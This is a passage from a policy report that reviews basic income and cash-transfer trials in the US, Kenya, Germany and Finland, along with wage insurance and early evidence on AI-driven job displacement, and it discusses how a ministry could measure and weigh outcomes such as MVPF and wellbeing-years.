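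Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients in the OpenResearch study used nearly all the money as it came, on purchases or time off work, rather than spreading it over their lifetimes. People who do this will probably respond in much the same way whether the payments have two years left to run or thirty. If so, the trial's estimate that households gave up 28 cents of income per extra dollar is a reasonable guide to a lasting payment. The estimate of about 50 cents from American lottery winners, which assumes that people plan over a lifetime, is a more cautious basis for a budget.

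Some decisions depend on the end date even for people who save nothing. Few people would retire early or give up a secure job for a payment that stops in three years. The charities running the payments repeatedly reminded recipients of the end date during the final year, and recipients seem to have acted on it. Towards the end, recipients were 7 percentage points more likely than the control group to be looking for work, and the employment gap between the two groups narrowed. The last main interviews were two to seven months before the final payment, so the headline estimates may already include some of this return to work. A permanent scheme would have no end date to prompt that return, so it would probably reduce work by more than the trial did.

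A short trial can also miss benefits that take time to appear. The payment's effect on starting businesses grew each year and was just short of statistical significance in the third year. Recipients in their twenties seemed to get slightly more education, though this could be due to chance. If these effects are real, higher earnings later would make up for some of the lost work.

### A trial that varied the duration

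GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, runs a basic income trial in two poor rural counties of Kenya. It pays every adult in randomly chosen villages, for a period that varies by village. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports the results after nearly two years.

| Group | Villages | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 44 | $0.75 a day for 12 years |
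| Short-term | 80 | $0.75 a day for two years |
| Lump sum | 71 | About $500, in two instalments two months apart |
| Control | 100 | Nothing |

When the researchers surveyed the villages in late 2019 and early 2020, adults in all three paid groups had received about the same amount, but only the long-term group expected much more to come. Any difference between the long-term and short-term villages should therefore come from the expectation of future payments.

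The prospect of continued payments seems to have encouraged people to invest. Long-term villages had 25% more non-farm businesses than control villages, and the net revenue of all their businesses was more than 50% higher. The short-term villages gained noticeably less, although the difference between the two groups is only borderline statistically significant. Banerjee and colleagues explain this difference with a model in which opening a business requires a large initial outlay. People receiving small regular payments have to save up for it, which is more worthwhile if the money will keep coming. Consistent with this, adults in the long-term villages were far more likely to join savings clubs, whose members pay in regularly and take turns to collect the pot.

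The lump sum helped businesses at least as much as the long-term payment but did less for mental health, perhaps because recipients who had invested their money had none left in reserve. None of the three groups worked fewer hours overall. People did less paid farm work and spent more time running their own businesses.

So a two-year trial in Kenya would have understated the economic gains from a lasting payment. This probably matters less in a rich country. The average Kenyan household in the trial owned 1.7 acres of land, and few had a bank account. Many could open a small shop with a few hundred dollars they could not otherwise raise. That sum buys little in Dallas or Chicago, where recipients started few businesses. Two members of the research team in the Kenyan trial are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, though the team chose its main outcomes in advance, which limits selective reporting.

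### Paying everyone instead of a few

The trial gave $1,000 a month to only a few people in each county, so employers and landlords had no reason to change wages or rents. They might if everyone received the payment. If many workers cut their hours at once, employers would have to offer higher wages, which would draw some people back and make the fall in work smaller nationally than in the trial. Extra spending in shops could also create jobs. But higher rents and prices would reduce what the payment buys. Corinth and Mayhew point out that a permanent, universal payment is also more likely than a pilot to change social norms about work. If not having a job became more ordinary, more people might stop working.

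The Kenyan basic income trial captures some of this because it paid whole villages. Payments in the long-term villages equalled about 15% of what control villages normally spent. Wages rose in farming and construction as recipients left paid work, and workers from outside the villages seem to have filled the gaps. Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in consumer prices, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful rise. Land values rose by more than the total amount households had received. Some of the increase came from new buildings and other improvements, and some may reflect a belief that the villages had become better places to live.

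Most of the benefit from higher land prices went to the recipients, who owned the land. By contrast, 79% of participants in the OpenResearch study rented their homes. If a national scheme pushed up rents, part of tenants' payments would go to their landlords. The study could not detect this effect, so it may overstate how much better off tenants would be.

A second Kenyan study was designed to measure effects on people who received nothing. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2019) examined one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in an area of 653 villages. GiveDirectly paid only households with thatched roofs, about a third of all households. The researchers divided the area into groups of neighbouring villages, then randomly chose two thirds of the villages in some groups and one third in others for payments. This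 let them compare places where a lot of money arrived nearby with places where little did.

Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, about the same increase as recipients. Most of their extra income came from wages, because local firms were selling more and paying their workers more. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when payments were at their peak.

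Egger and colleagues summarise these effects as a local multiplier, the total rise in local economic activity for each dollar transferred. They estimate it at 2.5 from spending and 2.3 from incomes. Their data for the first months after the payments are incomplete, which makes the estimates less precise, but it is reassuring that the two are similar because they come from largely separate data.

A multiplier this large depends on conditions that a national scheme in a rich country would not share:

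- Donors outside the area paid for the transfers, so nobody in the villages had to spend less to fund them.
- The payments were tiny compared with the Kenyan economy, so the central bank had no reason to respond. If a national scheme pushed up inflation, a central bank would probably raise interest rates and reduce spending.
- Many local businesses had time to spare. The typical non-farm business consisted of its owner alone, who saw about two customers an hour and could serve more without hiring anyone.
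- Households spent about 76 cents of each extra dollar on things produced locally. Residents of a rich country's towns buy much more from elsewhere.

According to Egger and colleagues, estimates of the multiplier on public spending in American regions often fall between 1.5 and 2. These estimates compare one region with another, so they leave out most of a central bank's response to a national programme. Spare capacity is harder to predict. If AI left many workers idle and made goods cheap to produce, a rich country might have plenty of spare capacity, but not necessarily in housing.

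The Kenyan findings on who gains are more likely to carry over to a permanent national scheme than the multiplier is. Businesses' gains depended mostly on how much money arrived in the surrounding area, whether or not their own village received any. A trial that compares recipients with their neighbours would miss these gains, and would understate the total effect if the neighbours benefit too.

### Where the money comes from

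Donors paid for the OpenResearch study and the German pilot, so every recipient gained the full payment. A national scheme needs taxes, and the population as a whole pays as much in tax as it receives in payments. Suppose a country has three adults, who earn $20,000, $50,000 and $110,000, and pays each of them $12,000 a year from a flat tax on earnings. The payments cost $36,000 and total earnings are $180,000, so the tax rate is 20%.

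| Earnings | Tax | Payment | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 | +$8,000 |
| $50,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 | +$2,000 |
| $110,000 | $22,000 | $12,000 | −$10,000 |

The lowest earner gains two thirds of what a trial participant would, which should mean a smaller income effect. But all three keep 20 cents less of each extra dollar they earn, which gives them a reason to work less that trial participants didn't have. So the trial could overstate or understate the fall in work among low earners.

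The trial enrolled no high earners, so it provides no direct evidence of how they would respond to a national scheme. The tax to fund the scheme would leave them poorer, which should lead them to work more, but it would also make extra work less rewarding. Vivalt and colleagues note that the income effects on rich and poor would not simply cancel out, because better-off recipients in their trial cut back on work more than poorer ones did.

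*Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium* (Weston, 2026) models a whole economy in which people decide how much to work, save and invest, and the government pools part of everyone's pay and shares it out equally. Each person has a belief about how others will respond if that person works more or less. In the model, a larger basic income reduces both work and welfare if people expect a weak response, and increases both if they expect a strong one. A trial that pays donated money can't show which case applies, because its payments don't depend on recipients' earnings.

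Weston also summarises a more detailed model by Daruich and Fernández, which follows people through twenty stages of life as they decide whether to go to college, save for retirement and give money to their children. In that model, a basic income makes people worse off overall, and future generations lose most, because higher taxes lead to less education, weaker skills and less capital. These losses outweigh the value of a safety net for adults who lose their jobs to automation. Ghatak and Maniquet conclude that a basic income may be reasonable in poor countries with badly functioning welfare systems, or as a short-term addition to other benefits.

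Daruich and Fernández's result is a serious warning for a scheme introduced today. It would matter less if AI greatly reduced the value of human skills, because taxes would then discourage people from acquiring skills that paid less anyway. The loss of capital would still matter, perhaps more than it does now, because machines would produce most of the income.

### Taxes and layoffs in an automated economy

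Automation also changes what a government can tax. If earnings in the three-person country fell by half, to $90,000, the same payments would require a 40% tax on wages. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey the options in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They expect that once AI can do all essential work, nearly all income will go to the owners of physical capital such as computing hardware and robots. They conclude that a basic income funded by taxes on capital, or a scheme that gives citizens capital directly, is most likely to reduce inequality permanently.

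The framework deliberately leaves out how people decide to work and save, so it can't predict how much taxes on capital would slow the investment that makes the payments affordable. It also treats profits on foreign-owned AI as lost to the domestic population, a serious problem for countries that buy most of their AI from abroad.

Some people hope that a basic income would slow layoffs by keeping up demand for what firms sell. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) examine this in *The AI Layoff Trap*, using a model in which several firms compete in the same industry. A firm that automates a task saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The worker it lays off then spends less, which costs the industry ℓ in lost sales. Because N firms share the market, the firm that made the decision bears only ℓ/N of that loss. Each further task is harder to automate than the one before, and k measures how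 fast the difficulty grows. A firm chooses:

share of tasks automated = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and automate a smaller share of tasks, (s − ℓ) / k. Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 per task, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products and replace 30% of their lost wages. Then the saving per task, s, is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the spending lost per task, ℓ, is half of the unreplaced 70% of the wage, or 0.35. With seven firms and k equal to 1, each firm deciding separately automates 65% of its tasks, although all of them would make higher profits if they all automated 35%.

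In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a basic income raises each firm's sales by the same amount whether or not that firm automates, so firms still automate 65% of tasks. Taxing profits doesn't change their decision either, and only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the excess automation. A basic income could make the problem worse if higher sales attracted new firms, because each firm would then bear a smaller share of the demand lost to automation.

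According to the paper, this result does not apply to every kind of basic income. Payments that go only to displaced workers would replace more of the lost wages and so reduce ℓ. The basic version of the model also holds wages fixed. If a basic income made workers harder to recruit and raised wages by 10%, the firms in the example would automate about 75% of tasks. The model also adds the payments to demand without subtracting the taxes that fund them from anyone's spending, so it may overstate how much a basic income would help sales. A ministry can reasonably conclude from the model that a basic income would support people who lose their jobs but should not be expected to save those jobs.

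### The pandemic years

All the American pilots that Corinth and Mayhew reviewed overlapped with the pandemic, the relief payments that followed or the period of high inflation. The federal government sent most households up to $1,200 per adult and $500 per child in spring 2020, then $600 per person around the end of the year and $1,400 per person in spring 2021. The last two rounds arrived after the OpenResearch payments had begun, and for a household of three they came to $6,000, equal to six months of those payments. Unemployed people also received a federal supplement of up to $600 a week, and in the second half of 2021 many parents got a larger child tax credit in monthly instalments.

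The control groups received pandemic relief too, so it doesn't bias the comparison. But the trials measured the effect of extra cash on people who were already getting unusual amounts of it. In normal times, a guaranteed income would do more good than the trials suggest if the relief had already met people's most urgent needs, and less if the pandemic made cash especially valuable.

Inflation makes the third year of the OpenResearch study harder to interpret. The payment stayed at $1,000 while prices rose faster than they had for decades. At 6% annual inflation, for example, $1,000 buys as much after three years as $840 did at the start. The benefits may therefore have faded partly because the payment bought less, and they might last longer under a scheme that raised payments in line with prices.

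The effect on work may have been unusually large in these years. Corinth and Mayhew cite a study by Lippold and Łuczywek, who compared parents whose children were just under six with parents whose slightly older children brought in a smaller tax credit. A 10% rise in income reduced employment by about 3.4% among parents of young children, roughly twice the response in the OpenResearch study.

Jobs were also easy to find by the time most of the pilots began, which made leaving one less risky. The OpenResearch results fit this explanation, since recipients cut back on work more in Texas, where employment was growing faster, than in Illinois. Texas also had lower living costs and less generous benefits, so the comparison is only suggestive. If AI made jobs scarce, people who still had one might be much more reluctant to leave, and the trials would then overstate how many would quit.

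The Kenyan trial shows how timing can alter a result. In *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020) found that recipients were still somewhat less likely to suffer hunger, sickness or depression, but had lost the extra income from the businesses they had started. Only months earlier, that income had been among the trial's most striking successes. The pandemic coincided with the lean season before the harvest, so the researchers couldn't separate their effects.

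### Payments that have lasted

The long-running Alaska Permanent Fund can be used to check these arguments. It pays all residents, including children, a yearly dividend that varies with the state's oil revenue. In 2019 it paid $1,606 each, or $6,424 for a family of four, a little over half of what an OpenResearch household got in a year. The dividend is universal and has no planned end date, so any effects on wages, local spending and attitudes to work have had time to develop.

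Corinth and Mayhew report two studies of the Alaska dividend's effect on work. Jones and Marinescu found no effect, with estimates close to zero. Feinberg and Kuehn, using survey data from 2005 to 2015, found that a 10% rise in income reduced work by up to 1.5% among men, 1.4% among single women and 1.8% among married women. Corinth and Mayhew's figure for the three-year OpenResearch study, for the same rise in income, is 1.8%. So neither Alaska study found that a lasting payment reduced work much more, relative to its size, than the three-year one did. Jones and Marinescu's estimate may also be lower because spending from the dividend created jobs, as spending from cash transfers in Kenya seems to have done.

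Alaska's dividend is too small to live on, so it cannot show how many people would stop working if they could manage without a wage. Oil wealth pays for it, so Alaskans have never had to accept a higher income tax in exchange, and their experience does not test the models' predictions about financing.

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina shares part of its casino profits with its members. The payments averaged about $4,000 a year for each adult in the period that Akee and colleagues studied, so a couple who both belonged to the tribe received about $8,000, two thirds of the OpenResearch payment. Akee and colleagues found no effect on whether parents worked, but the casino also brought jobs to the area, which may have hidden a small reduction in work.

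In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of education for the children by age 21. A three-year trial would have ended before any of these children turned 21.

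## Displaced workers, whom the trials mostly left out

A national scheme for an automated economy would have to support accountants, programmers and call-centre staff whose jobs had disappeared. The trials provide little direct evidence about such people. The organisers mostly recruited people on low or modest incomes and gave some of them extra money, at a time when AI had little effect on participants' jobs.

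### Who took part

The American pilots mainly enrolled people on low incomes, many of them women with children, and some served only one disadvantaged group. The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026), which counts more than 250 pilots over the past decade, describes payments to young parents in Baltimore, people leaving foster care in New York and people coming out of prison.

The OpenResearch study's income limit, 300% of the poverty level, was about $37,500 for a person living alone in 2019 and $64,000 for a household of three. A programmer living alone who earned $80,000 that year and lost the job in 2020 could not have joined. The German pilot had an income limit of €2,600 a month after tax and excluded people on long-term unemployment benefit. Both trials excluded people over 40, so neither can show how a 50-year-old with a mortgage and outdated skills would use the money.

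In the OpenResearch study, $1,000 a month raised the average household's income by about 40%, but it would replace only 15% of an $80,000 salary. A worker who lost that salary and received the payment would still be $68,000 a year worse off before tax. Replacing 40% of the salary would take about $2,700 a month.

Recipients in the OpenResearch study cut their hours because they could afford to, and those who began below the poverty line cut back less. Someone living on 15% of their old salary couldn't afford much time off and would probably keep looking for work. The effect on wellbeing is harder to guess, because German recipients saved more than a third of their payment, while a displaced worker would probably spend all of it on rent or a mortgage.

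On the other hand, money may help more when someone's income has just fallen. The Economic Security Project argues that cash has its largest effects at moments of transition, including layoffs. In Philadelphia, families who received cash for rent were half as likely to become homeless as families who did not. But families on the edge of homelessness need money more urgently than most newly laid-off office workers, many of whom still have savings.

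### What AI has done to jobs so far

AI's clearest effect on employment so far may be that firms hire fewer young people for office jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month in the records of ADP, a US payroll company. They sort occupations into five groups by how easily language models could take over their tasks. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. They see no sign of widespread job losses.

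Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Employment of young people in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because more young workers quit or were dismissed. The rate at which young workers left the most exposed occupations fell at least as much as the rate for the least exposed ones. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs, so the national pattern may not hold everywhere.

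AI's contribution to the gap is uncertain. Exposed and unexposed occupations had begun to diverge before generative AI spread, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 after adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs. Something else may be hurting graduate jobs, or AI may be affecting mainly the jobs that graduates do. Two findings point towards AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

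Research by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the campaign group RAISE US describes a similar slowdown in hiring (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers count 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, 1.5 million fewer than there would be if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". They warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

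French data show the same pattern. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Contract terminations also fell, and firms that use AI heavily employ about as many people in total as would be expected from employment at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop in hiring at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people in their twenties.

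Young people who miss out on these jobs don't necessarily end up unemployed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed.

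The payroll data suggest how both findings could be true. In November 2022, about 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. The 11% fall in employment in those occupations reduced the age group's total by about 6 percentage points, but growth in other occupations added about 4, so the total fell by 1.9%. A graduate who hoped to become an analyst but now works in a shop is still counted as employed in that total.

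Payments tied to layoffs would miss someone who has never had an office job to lose. She has no dismissal to prove or lost wage to insure, and she may not have worked long enough to qualify for unemployment insurance. A payment based on low income would reach her, but it would also go to many people AI has not affected. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, wants to use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, which could be open to people like her.

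Layoffs may still come. Dynan and colleagues point out that if demand for a skill declines slowly, some workers retire and new ones choose other fields, but many people lose their jobs if it drops sharply. In their most severe scenario, after 30 years there are 6% fewer workers than there would otherwise have been, the unemployment rate is 2 percentage points higher, and the share of adults in the labour force is 4 points lower. Most of the additional people without jobs would not be looking for one, so a benefit that requires people to search for work would miss them too.

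### What losing a job does to people

Studies of plant closures give the clearest evidence of how much harm layoffs cause. When a plant closes, everyone loses their job, whatever their health or performance, so researchers can be more confident that job loss caused any later illness.

Chan and colleagues describe a Danish study that found deaths 79% higher among displaced workers in the year of the closure and still 11% higher twenty years later. These increases are relative, so if two in every thousand workers would otherwise have died in a year, a 79% increase would mean about 3.6 deaths per thousand. The displaced workers also had a higher risk of suicide and of death or hospital treatment due to traffic accidents, alcohol-related disease and mental illness. Income support in Denmark's strong welfare state did not prevent this harm, though it may have limited it.

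Losing a job also harms life satisfaction and mental health by more than the lost income can explain, and the harm grows the longer someone is out of work. Some people do not fully recover even after finding another job, which researchers call scarring. A recent American study with improved methods cast doubt on scarring, but a German study using the same methods found that the effects lasted at least five years after people returned to work. Scarring may be especially severe for people who are unemployed when young.

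Money seems to reduce the harm of losing a job. One study found that plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Wealthier workers coped better in the United States, but wealth made no difference in Europe. Europeans also have different attitudes to work, so differences in benefits may not explain the whole gap. A comparison between American states avoids some of this problem and shows that more generous unemployment benefits reduced the effect of unemployment on suicide risk and self-rated health.

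Attitudes to work also affect how much unemployment harms people. Across 29 studies, unemployment reduced wellbeing more in countries where people feel a stronger obligation to work. A European study found that depression fell by 23% when people passed their country's early retirement age, although their government benefits and social activities did not increase significantly. The British research on unemployed partners and neighbours suggests that the harm is also smaller where unemployment is common.

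But widespread joblessness could also make losing a job more dangerous. In the Danish study, the increase in deaths was larger where local unemployment was high, perhaps because people were less likely to find another job. High unemployment can also reduce the wellbeing of people who still have jobs, because they worry about losing their jobs or stay in ones they dislike. A ministry shouldn't assume that the harm per person will shrink as displacement spreads.

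None of this evidence measures how much a regular payment would help someone who has just lost a job. The cash trials mostly paid people who had not been laid off, and the closure studies measured the harm of layoffs without testing a payment. Three other schemes come closer because they paid people who were already out of work or had lost pay.

### Finland's experiment with unemployed people

In January 2017, Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, began paying 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years. It drew them at random from people across the country aged 25 to 58 who were receiving basic unemployment support. Participation was mandatory, so people's views of basic income could not affect who was in the paid group. The other people on the same benefit formed the control group.

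The payment was about the same as the unemployment benefit after tax, so it did not make recipients richer while they were out of work. But they no longer had to look for work to receive it, and they kept it if they found a job. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculated that this cut the share of a full-time wage lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits by 23 percentage points. On a job paying €2,000 a month, a recipient would therefore keep about €460 more than someone in the control group.

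Despite this stronger incentive, recipients worked about as much as the control group in the first year. Between November 2017 and October 2018, they worked 78 days on average, six more than the control group. But at the start of 2018, the government tightened the conditions for ordinary unemployment benefits, which affected the control group more. Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of that reform from that of the basic income.

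The first-year result is still useful to a government deciding whether to attach conditions to support. Removing the duty to look for work did not reduce employment, and Verho and his co-authors found that many recipients kept using employment services they no longer had to attend. Letting recipients keep the payment after they found work didn't raise employment either. Long-term unemployed people often face obstacles such as poor health or outdated skills, which a better reward for working doesn't remove.

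In a telephone survey near the end of the experiment, recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 in the control group. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered. The researchers also did not survey participants before the payments began, so they could not check whether respondents in the two groups had started out alike.

Lee bounds, the check that trims the group with the higher response rate, show how much this matters. The analyst would have to remove about 35% of the recipients who answered:

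share removed = (31 − 20) / 31 ≈ 0.35

If life satisfaction has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, removing the happiest 35% would lower the recipients' average by about 1.1 points, and removing the least happy 35% would raise it by the same amount. The half-point gain could then reflect a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 1.6. The survey result is consistent with the German pilot's but too uncertain to confirm it.

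The experiment also missed the workers AI is most likely to displace from established careers. Kela drew its 2,000 recipients only from people on the basic unemployment benefit, whereas Finns who have recently lost a steady job usually receive a higher, earnings-related benefit from an unemployment fund.

### Wage insurance for workers hurt by trade

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one part of the difference. The United States has offered it to some older workers through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. In its usual form, it covered workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid less than $50,000 a year:

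yearly payment = ½ × (old pay − new pay), up to $10,000 in total over two years

Someone whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 would receive $5,000 a year and reach the $10,000 limit after two years. Someone whose pay fell from $80,000 to $45,000 would be due $17,500 a year and reach the limit in about seven months. A scheme for displaced professionals would need much higher limits to last two years.

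Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who lost a job just before the scheme's age limit of 50 with people who lost one just after. The two groups are much alike, except that only the older workers can claim straight away, so if they do clearly better, the insurance is the most likely reason. Using linked records of workers and their employers, they found that eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the long run, mostly because they spent less time out of work. They estimate that the scheme paid for itself, even on cautious assumptions.

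Wage insurance shortened the time people spent out of work, whereas the OpenResearch payments lengthened it. The difference is probably because people could claim the insurance only after they had found a job. Wage insurance is therefore a promising option for a government that wants to protect incomes without discouraging work.

Wage insurance has two limits that matter for a much more automated economy. It helps only if there are jobs to take, and the comparison around age 50 can't show whether insured workers took jobs that others would have had. If vacancies became scarce, helping some people return to work faster might make others wait longer. The scheme also gives nothing to people who never had a better-paid job to lose, which so far includes many of the young people missing from office work.

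### The AI Dividend

The AI Dividend, which began payments in 2026, is aimed at the people whom the larger trials left out. According to a report republished by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), it pays $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 workers who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. Two non-profits run it: the AI Commons Project, which works on basic income, and What We Will, which advocates for workers affected by AI. BIEN says the scheme does not meet its definition of a basic income because it pays only selected people.

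The initial funding of $300,000 covers 25 people for a year, before running costs. The organisers hope to distribute $3 million in 2026, enough for 250 people, and to persuade large AI companies to contribute.

Neither BIEN nor Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* mentions a control group or a planned evaluation. Without a control group, any rise in recipients' employment would be as hard to interpret as the before-and-after figures from the US city pilots. Adding one would not help much at the program's size. If half of the participants were in work at the end, a trial with 50 people in each group could reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more. With 250 in each group, the minimum would be about 12 or 13 points.

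The AI Dividend can still offer practical lessons, such as how to decide who has lost work to AI. Gizmodo reports that some companies are suspected of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they wanted to make for other reasons, while Epic Games said its more than 1,000 layoffs had nothing to do with AI. Employers' explanations are therefore poor evidence of who should qualify. The scheme also counts lost opportunities, so it could cover a freelance illustrator with fewer commissions or a graduate who can't find a first job, but these losses are even harder to prove.

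Interviews could also show what recipients spend the money on, whether they look for work in the same field, and how long they wait before accepting lower pay. If more people apply than the organisers can afford to pay, choosing recipients by lottery would create a control group at little extra cost.

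## Which outcomes to measure, and how to weigh them

Before a ministry makes the first payment in its own trial, it has to choose what to measure and decide which results would lead it to expand, change or drop the scheme. If it waits for the results, supporters and opponents can each pick the outcomes that suit them. The two reviews of the American city pilots reached opposite conclusions partly because they defined employment differently.

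### Nine outcomes

| Outcome | Instrument | Data source | Frequency | Decision it informs | Main trials that recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household earnings and hours | Pay and weekly hours of every adult | Payroll or tax records; survey for hours | Quarterly | How much lost work to budget for | Both (German recipients lived alone at the start) |
| Material hardship | Skipped meals, unpaid rent, postponed care | Survey | Every six months | Size of the payment, and whether it rises with prices | OpenResearch study |
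| Life satisfaction | One question, scored 0 to 10 | Survey | Every six months | Whether the gains justify the cost | Both |
| Mental health | Perceived Stress Scale and a depression questionnaire | Survey; health records | Every six months | Whether to add health services | Both |
| Purpose | "Worthwhile" question and a short scale | Survey | Yearly | Whether to offer voluntary jobs or projects as well as cash | German pilot |
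| Autonomy | Short scale on control over one's own life | Survey | Yearly | Whether to attach conditions | German pilot |
| Unpaid contribution | Hours of care and volunteering | Time diaries | Two days a month | Whether unpaid work makes up for lost paid work | Both, in part |
| Local prices and wages | Rents, shop prices, advertised pay | Rent and price surveys, job adverts | Monthly | Whether to build housing alongside the scheme | Neither (the Kenyan trials did) |
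| Tax revenue | Taxes and contributions paid, benefits received | Tax and benefit records | Yearly | What tax rate the scheme needs | Both, as estimates |

Measures of earnings and hours should cover the whole household because partners accounted for about half of the reduction in hours in the OpenResearch study. Vivalt and colleagues knew much less about partners than about participants. A government could link the tax records of every adult in the household, provided it asks for permission early and again later. In the study, 78.7% of participants had agreed to share their records by the first interview and 87.5% by the last. The team could match nearly everyone who gave a full Social Security number, but giving it was optional.

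To measure purpose, a ministry could use a question that Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked the public since April 2011. People rate from 0 to 10 how far they feel "the things you do in your life are worthwhile". Researchers could then compare participants with the whole population, which would help them judge whether disappointment has lowered the control group's answers. Asking a few more questions about purpose would reduce the effect of random error in any single answer.

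Surveys should also ask people without a job whether they want one. Chan and colleagues find that choice matters more to wellbeing than whether someone works, so averaging contented early retirees with frustrated job seekers gives little information about either group.

### The marginal value of public funds

Nine results can point in different directions, so a ministry also needs a way to weigh them. Economists often use the marginal value of public funds (MVPF), which is what recipients gain from a policy divided by what it costs the government after changes in tax revenue:

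MVPF = value to recipients / (payment + lost revenue)

An MVPF of 1 means that each euro of net public cost gives recipients a euro of benefit. In the German pilot, recipients got €1,200 a month. Bernhard and colleagues estimate that public revenue fell by about €94 a month per recipient, made up of €49 in social insurance contributions, €42 in income tax and €3 in extra unemployment benefit:

1,200 / (1,200 + 94) ≈ 0.93

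A government would therefore spend about €1.08 to give a recipient one euro. The estimate of lost revenue has a margin of about ±€131, so the MVPF could be from 0.84 to 1.03. At the upper end, recipients would have paid slightly more tax than they would have without the transfer.

In the OpenResearch study, the government lost about 4 cents in tax per dollar transferred, which gives an MVPF of 1/1.04, or 0.96. Vivalt and colleagues describe it as close to one. The loss was small, and mostly payroll tax, because participants paid little income tax. It would be larger for better-paid recipients. If households gave up 50 cents of income per dollar received, as American lottery winners did, and would have paid 30% tax on that income, the loss would be 15 cents and the MVPF 0.87. Benefits to children that appear only in adulthood would raise the MVPF, but a three-year trial can't measure them.

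An MVPF slightly below 1 doesn't settle whether the payment is worthwhile, because a euro may matter more to the recipient than to the taxpayer. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for judging spending proposals, has a formula for this:

welfare weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

Officials first adjust incomes for household size. A pound given to a group with half the national median income then counts as about £2.46. If the money came from people on the median income, a payment with an MVPF of 0.93 would be worthwhile for any group whose median income is more than about 6% below the national median. The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate, so the manual also requires officials to show unweighted results.

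### What people's own choices reveal

The German calculation treats the payment as worth exactly €1,200 to recipients, even though they also changed how much they worked. The justification is the envelope theorem, which Kasy and Lehner explain in their Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief. A recipient could carry on as before and enjoy the extra money, so the payment can't leave them worse off. They had already arranged their work and free time to suit themselves, so for a small payment, rearranging them adds almost no further benefit. What recipients do with their time therefore affects the calculation only by changing tax revenue.

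If people are the best judges of their own lives, a ministry needs to know only what it paid and how much revenue it lost. This is a serious objection to measuring a long list of outcomes. The same reasoning implies that a work requirement can never make recipients better off, because it only removes options. It doesn't count against offering jobs as well as cash, because a voluntary job guarantee adds an option.

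The argument weakens when workers and employers bargain over pay. A worker who receives €1,200 a month can hold out for better terms, which would make the payment worth more than its face value, but an employer might also offer less to someone who can now live on a lower wage. Bernhard and colleagues looked for both effects. Recipients said they would accept a pay cut of 10.6% before quitting, compared with 10.8% for controls, which suggests that bargaining changed little. But a national scheme could change bargaining much more than payments to 107 people did.

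The envelope argument also assumes that people could have chosen differently. Someone who has applied for 200 jobs without success hasn't chosen leisure, so their time out of work isn't evidence of what they want. Recipients' choices also don't account for some effects on other people, such as tenants whose rent rises. The argument therefore supports not counting freely chosen time off as a failure of the scheme, but it gives little reason to stop asking recipients how they are.

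### Wellbeing-years

British government guidance offers a way to put a money value on those answers. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) defines a wellbeing-year, or WELLBY, as a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends a central value of £13,000 per WELLBY, and HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* gives the range as £10,000 to £16,000. Officials based the lower bound on the value they already place on a year of good health, and the upper bound on research into what people would pay for greater life satisfaction.

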